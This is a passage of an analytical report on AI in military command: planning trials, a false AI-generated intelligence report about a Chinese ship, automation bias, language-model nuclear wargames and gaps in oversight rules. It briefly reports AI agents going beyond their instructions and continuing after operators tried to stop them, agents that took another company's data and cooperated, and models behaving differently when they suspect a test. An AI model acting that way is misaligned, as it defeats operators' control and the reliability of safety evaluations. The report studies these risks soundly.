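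An incident in ordinary commercial use, with the protections on and an achievable task, would remove most of that objection, especially if the agent kept going after its operator tried to stop it. Researchers could also repeat the institute's 122 runs with the filters on and the tasks corrected. If no agent went beyond its instructions, sceptics would have better grounds for blaming the test conditions, but the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent. For an agent that companies run thousands of times a day, that could mean dozens of incidents daily.

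## Whether commanders decide better with AI and catch its errors

A commander who relies on AI also has trouble detecting its errors, because a flawed plan or a false intelligence report can look just like a sound one. Officials who favour AI in command networks claim that it helps commanders make better decisions and that a human in the loop will catch its mistakes. Testing the first claim requires comparing decisions made with and without the software, while testing the second requires knowing which outputs were wrong and counting how many of them people stopped.

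### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) and a larger version called MASH. Software developers spend two weeks building and testing tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Six companies and one in-house military team took part in most of the trials.

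| Trial | Task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Working out which actions are possible and allowed, such as attacking or resupplying | About seven times faster with AI | No more than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | AI: 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people: 3 in 16 minutes | AI "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | AI: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | Viable plans: 97% for the best AI tool, 48% for people |
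| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching capabilities to them and drafting courses of action, in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time of one, by one officer's estimate | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint air and space problems, with and without AI tools | No figures | No figures |

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read. The department also said that in one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

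Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, was more cautious, saying that not all of the software's plans would have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor but didn't allow for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

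By Breaking Defense's calculation, the software produced plans 400 times faster than people did, but that figure excludes the time needed to check them. If an officer needed two minutes per plan (an invented figure), checking ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. Checking only three would take six minutes and still save time, but the officer would have to trust the software to put the best ones first.

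### The 97 percent result

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result for AI. American, Canadian and British operators had to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 48 percent of the human plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans.

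The gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary work. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately set unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one relatively junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The software received the same material, but the winning tool's developers had reformatted it so that the tool could use all of it. Still, real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, and a program that can use all 20 pages would be useful then.

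Weather is a more serious gap in the evidence. Claude gave cloud as an example of what the software had missed in DASH 2. The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97 percent score is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved the problem.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley doesn't name the judges, give the number of operators or report scores for the other tools. Judges who knew which plans came from a machine might have rated them more generously or more harshly. Because the Air Force picked the best of several tools afterwards, that tool's score may partly reflect luck.

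The claim is about commanders' decisions, but the judges rated plans, and none of the published figures measures how well commanders choose among them. A commander with ten viable plans can still choose badly. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software performed all 13 and got each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, the whole plan would be right only about 67 percent of the time. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in real operations.

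MASH was a first attempt to join several steps, with tools from different companies passing results to one another. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one job and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that decisions appeared much faster in early results, but his team was still analysing the data. Error rates will matter more here than in the earlier trials because one tool's mistake becomes the next tool's input.

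The July 2026 trial measured crews with and without the companies' tools, which is the right comparison. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew led by a Space Force member who had to deal with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, but gives no results for speed or accuracy. For now, the trials are good evidence that software can draft options quickly, but only suggestive evidence that commanders who use it decide better.

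### Two meanings of "in the loop"

Claude and his colleagues all expect a human to make the final decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund gives the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" unusual meanings. He says a human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop makes only the final choice, after the computer has produced, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations.

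Ohlund's human on the loop is still in the loop by the more common definition, because nothing happens without that person's approval. Ohlund's distinction matters for catching errors, because an officer who helped build a plan knows its assumptions, while one who receives a finished list may have no particular reason to doubt any of it.

### The report about the Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that people had approved a false intelligence report produced with AI and passed it on that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

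The report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second use may have done as much harm as the first because, as Ynetnews explains, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, so they had less reason to question where the central claim came from.

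US forces moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. All four said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party and only two described the aircraft, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

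Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

If CNN's sources are right, there was a human in the loop at every stage. The analyst saw the chatbot's answer, and other people received the report, planned the interception and prepared to carry it out, but nobody caught the error until the last check. Supporters of human oversight can fairly count that check as a success, but aircraft were already in the air by then, and CNN's sources did not explain why officials took another look. If a standing rule required it, the safeguard would probably work again, but it might not if one officer just happened to have doubts.

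People also act on false information when no chatbot is involved. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet, investigators partly blamed "expectation and false belief" that the ship's data link and its system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed. But AI can make convincing false reports easier to produce, and veteran intelligence officials told CNN that it also adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. They worried that younger analysts who are used to these tools might trust them too readily.

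### Experiments on automation bias

Controlled experiments can measure this kind of trust, although many of them use students or members of the public. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while the others had only the instruments. When the aid did not report an event, students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

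The difference of 38 percentage points is large, and the task resembles monitoring a warning display. But students risk nothing by making a mistake in a simulator. Trained officers might check the aid more carefully, or less carefully after months in which it had always been right.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to intelligence work. They tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice from AI or a human analyst to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, a short introductory course could increase automation bias before further training reduced it.

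Military users can also trust AI too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help. In DASH 3, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen started out sceptical and came to trust the software more, although she described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions". Her growing trust was justified if she could reliably spot what was wrong with the other 20 percent. The Air Force collected data on workload and teamwork during the trials, but the results it has announced don't include how many bad plans the operators caught.

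### Why most alarms can be false

The checker's job is harder when the events are rare, even with an excellent detector. In an example with invented figures, a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm in every 10,000 checks, and one check in a million involves a real attack.

In 100 million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real would therefore be:

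99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent.

An officer who hears that the detector "catches 99 percent of attacks" could easily assume that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. After dozens of false alarms, the same officer might make the opposite mistake and dismiss every alarm.

If a second detector is just as good and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99 percent when both raise the alarm. But if officers act only when both agree, they will miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent. A human checker could provide a similar benefit only if they used information that the detector didn't have.

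The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis made an attack 1,000 times more likely, so that one occurred during one check in 1,000, an alarm from the same single detector would be right about 91 percent of the time. Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but if they overestimate the danger, they will believe false alarms more readily. Something similar may have happened with the Chinese ship. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the United States was fighting a war over its vow to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a report of nuclear components in the region would have seemed plausible.

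### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

US officials have openly said that their forces used Maven to find targets in Iran. The United States and Israel together claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the campaign, which Hehir says is more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. These figures, like the earlier ones for Maven, measure speed and volume, not accuracy.

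The bombing of the school in Minab is also well established, but AI's role in it is not. The school stood next to an Iranian military compound. ProPublica reported that, within days, investigators using public sources had found video showing that a US-made Tomahawk missile was probably responsible.

People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the error occurred because US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the error instead to a missed note identifying one of the targets as a school. Both accounts could be true if one database was out of date and a correction existed elsewhere.

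The claim that an AI targeting platform relied on the outdated information is still an allegation. The three senators cited public reports of it when they asked for an investigation. Lawmakers have also asked whether a human verified the target, but they had not received an official explanation when Air Force Times published its article.

Even if AI did process the old data, a human staff using the same database could have produced the same coordinates. The case against AI would be stronger if investigators found that the pace of AI-assisted targeting had left nobody enough time to check. Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage of qualified checkers therefore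 predates the current software, though faster software gives those who remain more to check.

Supporters and critics may also mean different things by accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff without AI strikes 500 targets and misidentifies 2 percent of them, which makes 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the staff strike 4,000 targets, it makes 40. Each strike would be less likely to hit the wrong target, but more people could die by mistake. An investigation of Minab alone can't establish which effect was larger in Iran. For that, investigators would need records of which targets AI proposed, who checked them and what the missiles hit.

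### Trials that would settle the two claims

The Air Force could test whether AI improves decisions by randomly assigning experienced staffs to work with or without it on the same problems. Some problems should be familiar, and the data should include weather and an enemy's attempts at deception. Each commander would choose one plan, and an opposing team would fight against it in a simulation. Outside judges would score the outcome without knowing which staffs had used AI, and the time taken would include checking.

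Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If AI raised the share of good decisions from 80 to 90 percent, the organisers would need about 200 independent decisions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. DASH 2 had roughly 20 problems. If the staffs with AI decided faster but no better, advocates could still defend the software for jobs where time is the main constraint, but not as a general aid to judgement.

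To test whether a human in the loop catches errors, organisers would need to plant errors, for example by inserting false claims into a small, random share of AI-written reports. They could then count how many false claims the officers caught and how many sound reports they wrongly rejected. Some officers would get the original intelligence along with the report, and others would get only the report. The organisers would also vary the time allowed, since officers who can catch an error in an hour may miss it in two minutes.

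If officers caught all of 300 planted errors, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That would be good enough for supply forecasts but not for missile warning. A further exercise could send one false report through an entire headquarters, with a controller ready to stop it before anyone moved real forces. If the report regularly got as far as orders to aircrews, officials could no longer claim that a human in the loop makes AI safe. If officers who were short of time but had separate evidence almost always stopped it early, critics would have to narrow their objection to decisions where no such evidence exists.

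## Whether AI models escalate crises

AI can mislead a commander even when all its facts are right, if its advice is too biased towards force. Researchers have looked for this bias by having language models play or advise states in fictional crises.

### Payne's 21 games

In the best-known test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another in pairs as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

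Both sides moved at the same time each turn. A model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each option a number hidden from the models, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps, which the opponent couldn't tell was accidental.

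The widely quoted figure that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons means that at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Two of the options above 450 are only threats, one to destroy cities and the other a final warning. Payne notes three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and no strike followed, only 17 games would have involved a strike. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports a detonation in 20 games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons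 in simulated war scenarios* (2026) claims that all the models used the weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, but GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only 64 percent of its games. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered it.

Nuclear use also looks more common as a share of games than as a share of decisions. Payne counted 28 times that models chose an action of 450 or more with at least one turn remaining. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions, or about 11 percent.

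All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached 450 on the scale in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

### The same model in other tests

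Two other studies from 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on a single move against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

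| Study | Task | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play against a rival over many turns | Reached 450 or more in 17% of open-ended games and 100% of deadline games |
| Touchent | Choose one move against an opponent that can't retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

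The differences between these tests evidently affect the results more than any fixed tendency of GPT-5.2 does. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reported an even more peaceful result. In 60 runs of a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis, 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation. But the game allowed at most four moves, and the real crisis had ended peacefully.

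Jensen and colleagues found that 8 to 22 percent of the answers on escalation were nuclear threats, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

### The 2024 studies and human players

Earlier models were unpredictable too. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI agents each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. The agents could choose from 27 actions, and each game began from one of three situations, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some built up arms against one another, which in rare cases ended in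 the use of nuclear weapons.

Newer models still escalate in some games, and their behaviour is still hard to predict. But the 2026 studies used different rules, so they can't show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and the instructions. Their aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's actions or first had the model simulate the team's discussion. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction between the players, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's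 background.

Comparisons between models and human players remain scarce, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which tests models in simulations designed for training people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but those standards come from real crises, and people may also use nuclear weapons freely in a game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the researcher Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the death and suffering it would cause. If so, officers playing Payne's game might have escalated almost as much as the models did.

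### How far the games steer the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The player who took the stronger action gained territory, and casualties did not affect who won. The game treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could attack the other's capital and win. Threatening to destroy cities also gained much less territory unless either player had already used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the prompt told players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

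But the rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because it differed between models under the same rules. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games even though it lost all four it played against other models. When Touchent's test was run in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was level or ahead, although launching was always the winning move.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can have large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when it was already winning. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, and was 37 percent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. A headquarters would therefore learn little from a test that used different instructions from its own.

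Models may also realise that a crisis is not real. Touchent told them they were in an academic game because some otherwise refused to discuss a nuclear strike. It is unclear which way this affects the results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines the model behind most of the UK institute's July incidents, explains that tests may overstate bad behaviour if a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, or understate it if the model thinks researchers are checking its conduct. *SayDo* (2026) found some evidence of the second effect in simulated robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't. But in another case, a model reasoned that the test probably called for it to carry out a dangerous instruction, and did so.

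### Why advice still matters

Critics of these simulations also point out that no military proposes to let a chatbot decide on nuclear war. Payne agrees, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. But RAND (2020) observed that an AI system with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. A system that drafts a commander's list of options would have some influence over the result.

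The instability that Jensen and colleagues found would affect such a list. In 24 percent of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. Whether the commander's list included a nuclear threat could therefore depend on which run a staff officer used.

The advice also varied by country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an analyst who used a model to predict North Korea's next move might get an exaggerated forecast and recommend a harsher response.

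The models in Payne's games never made concessions, which is worrying for the same reason. A staff that relied on such a model might never show the commander a way to back down. However, models may offer milder advice when they can write their own options. Jensen and colleagues allowed this in a small follow-up, and 40 of the 136 answers proposed something that wasn't on the list. Twelve of those differed from the model's usual choice, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force.

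None of these studies measured whether the models' advice would change a human leader's decision. Automation bias makes some effect likely, but a president could still reject every nuclear option on the list.

### When two automated defences meet

Crises could also escalate without any advice from a language model, if two countries' automated defences reacted to each other. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of border patrol systems that start firing on one another by accident. An invented case shows how this might happen:

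1. A navigation fault sends country A's patrol drone across the border.
2. Country B's system identifies the drone as an intruder and jams its signals.
3. A's system classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and switches on its missile radars.
4. B's system classifies the radars as preparation to fire and destroys one.
5. A's system fires at the launcher responsible, and B's system fires back.

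Both systems have followed their rules, and neither government has decided to fight. Officers in B may never learn about the navigation fault. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that people can mistake such errors for deliberate attacks.

Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each system responds. If A's system responds with *a* times the force it has just met and B's with *b* times, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1. If both are 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the original event. At ten seconds per response, that takes less than two minutes. If B's figure is only 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. One country's restraint can therefore be enough to end the exchange, although that country may have to accept some losses. Governments may not choose restraint, however. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving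 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their automated rules to look tough in negotiations.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human oversight may only delay escalation unless every side has a way to stop it. That is true if the human approves every response. An officer who refuses to return fire could still stop the escalation if there is time to notice it.

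The evidence for this mechanism is mostly an analogy with financial markets. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in about 36 minutes, according to *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022). Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. Nobody has the authority to stop both armies the way an exchange can stop all its traders, and a hotline between governments would help only if they could use it in time.

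Payne's games offer a little more evidence. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of them, and opponents couldn't tell an accident from an attack because they saw only the action. Sometimes the model that had the accident chose to exploit the impression that it was reckless. But Payne built the accidents into the game, and the players were language models choosing freely rather than defence systems following fixed rules.

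Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation could also make escalation less likely by giving leaders more time. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommends evaluating how far new systems could escalate a conflict. A government could begin by connecting two copies of its own defence software in a simulator, feeding them thousands of false alarms and counting how often the exchange escalated, though it would still have to guess how a rival's software would respond.

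### The experiment that would tell most

Jensen and colleagues want researchers to give their scenarios to human experts and to study how people and models work together. The most informative experiment would combine the two by measuring how much an AI adviser changes experts' decisions.

Researchers would randomly assign teams of officers and officials to four groups, and all the teams would face the same crises. One group would get options from a human staff and another from an AI system set up as a real headquarters would use it. The third would get options from an AI system deliberately made forceful, and the fourth from one deliberately made restrained. Teams could make concessions, ask for more information or wait, and they would earn no points for territory.

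The difference between the forceful and restrained groups would show how much advice affects decisions. Comparing the ordinary AI group with the human-staff group would show whether teams escalate more with the software than with the people it would assist. If 5 percent of teams threatened nuclear use with a human staff and 15 percent did so with AI, researchers would need about 140 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running that many teams would be expensive, since *LLMs as Strategic Actors* notes that good simulations require expert facilitators and trained participants.

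If the decisions were much the same in all four groups, a model's behaviour in a game like Payne's would matter little for military command. If teams tended to follow the advice, armed forces would need to test each model for a tendency to favour force before using it, and again after every update. Such testing would be hard to fit into the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new models into use.

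## What existing rules leave uncovered when AI enters command networks

A model can do well in every test and still fail in service. When OpenAI's agents went wrong in July 2026, they took internal data from another company. A system with similar faults inside a military command network might be able to alter a target list, redirect ammunition or send an order to troops trained to obey at once. Existing rules deal mainly with autonomous weapons and the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They let the armed forces decide how to use AI in most of the rest of the command network.

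### What makes a military failure different

Officers responding to a malfunction may need the failing system itself, because it supplies their picture of the battle. Other headquarters may also have the same problem. GenAI.mil gives more than two million people access to models from a handful of companies, so a fault in one model could affect all its users at once.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five headquarters each use a different model, and each model has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a new kind of decoy for a missile launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all five use the same model, the chance is one in 100, and an officer who doubted the answer and called another headquarters would hear the same mistake and might take it as confirmation.

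Outsiders caught much of what went wrong in 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research later examined how the agents had cooperated. Few independent researchers have the clearance to do similar work on a classified network, and those who do may know too little about either AI or nuclear operations. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable said that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations, while policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules.

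Rivalry between governments creates a danger that a company doesn't face. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), rival governments may assume the worst about each other's AI, for example that the other side has connected automated launches to its early-warning system. A government that believed this could mistake a malfunction for an attack. The country with the malfunction might also be slow to admit it, since that would reveal a weakness.

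### Isolated networks and AI defenders

Armed forces also have advantages that OpenAI lacked. They can "air-gap" a network, physically separating it from others so that an agent has no route out. Specialists at the federation's 2025 workshop suggested this for nuclear systems and noted that much of the US nuclear command network is too old to run modern AI, which gives it some protection for now. Military units also keep people on watch at all hours, have a clear chain of command and practise working with damaged equipment.

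AI could strengthen these defences. The Federation of American Scientists lists searching for cyber vulnerabilities among the uses of AI that could reduce nuclear risk, since defenders could repair a weakness before an enemy found it. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because AI helped the company analyse an attack in hours instead of days.

This argument holds for break-ins and escapes, but an air gap does not protect against a false reading inside the network. It is also hard to maintain in a command network, which exists to connect systems. Jiang (2026) points out that satellite internet has blurred the line between space and cyberspace, so a cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command. Someone also has to carry each new model across the gap, and Hegseth's 30-day target would make those crossings frequent. An air gap also keeps out anyone outside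 the network who could help.

An AI defender that can disconnect equipment by itself would also need limits, because a false alarm could make it cut off a working radar.

### Rules for weapons, but few for advice

The main US rule on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops and fields them. It also requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

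The directive's larger limitation is that it covers only weapon systems. Headquarters software that suggests targets but is not part of a weapon generally falls outside it. The law of armed conflict still requires the officer who approves a strike to take feasible precautions to verify the target, but it doesn't specify how the department should test the software or how much time the officer needs. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was even further outside the directive's scope, since it only answered an analyst's question.

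In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a broader framework as part of its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. Military AI and autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way for them to intervene or end the operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

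The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. The repository and the targeting records would help investigators with cases like Minab, where AI's role is still unclear. However, the requirements centre on the use of force, so they might not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

Enforcement is another weak point. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut, the office would probably test less of the AI work it is taking on, which is the department's fastest-growing area.

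The draft is not yet law. The House passed its version of the act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and defence spending at the same time, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. By then, lawmakers were also trying to add chip export restrictions to the final bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

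A Pentagon memo published on 3 December sets out steps for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The new four-star command could therefore begin work before Congress has agreed on rules for its weapons. Even if Congress passes a law, the administration might not comply. It has already refused to follow some congressional directions on defence or disputed Congress's authority to give them, according to War on the Rocks. Lawmakers may have to use their control of the budget to enforce the rules.

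### Guidance for nuclear command

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States had no known agreed guidance on where AI belongs in NC3 and no agreed way to compare AI with other improvements. If the aim is to give a president more time to decide, for example, a change in nuclear doctrine might achieve as much at less risk. The report's findings came from an unclassified workshop of 30 people, so secret guidance could exist. But the participants included people from the executive branch and Congress, and apparently none could point to any.

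No public rule since then has filled the gap. The defence authorisation law for 2025 had already stated, as policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and Strategic Command has pledged to keep a human in the loop, but neither sets a test that a proposed system must pass. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for a testing regime designed for nuclear systems, and reported that testing lagged behind the development of new uses.

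The Senate committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that it does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. Software could still identify an attack, rank targets and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

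A simple engineering rule could cover some of these earlier steps. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe "default-to-delay", under which strange inputs would automatically slow a nuclear command system down instead of speeding up the alarm. Petrov did much the same in 1983 when he treated an odd-looking attack warning as a malfunction. An enemy could exploit the rule by deliberately sending strange signals to delay a response to a real attack. The United States can tolerate that delay better than countries with more vulnerable arsenals because it has missile submarines.

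The American network is old, and its modernisation was still at an early stage in 2025. Officials therefore have some time to keep AI out of its components, which is much easier before engineers have designed them around AI.

### Where civilian law stops

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Act still covers a model that is also sold to civilians, so the European Commission could have it withdrawn from the market. But that would not give the Commission power over a copy that an army was running for itself, so national governments would have to write their own rules for that copy.

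The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem because its orders would go to companies. If a headquarters used a model through the developer's servers, an order to shut the model down could cut off the headquarters along with the model's other users. Homeland Security would not have to consult the Secretary of War first, so a commander in the middle of an operation might get no warning.

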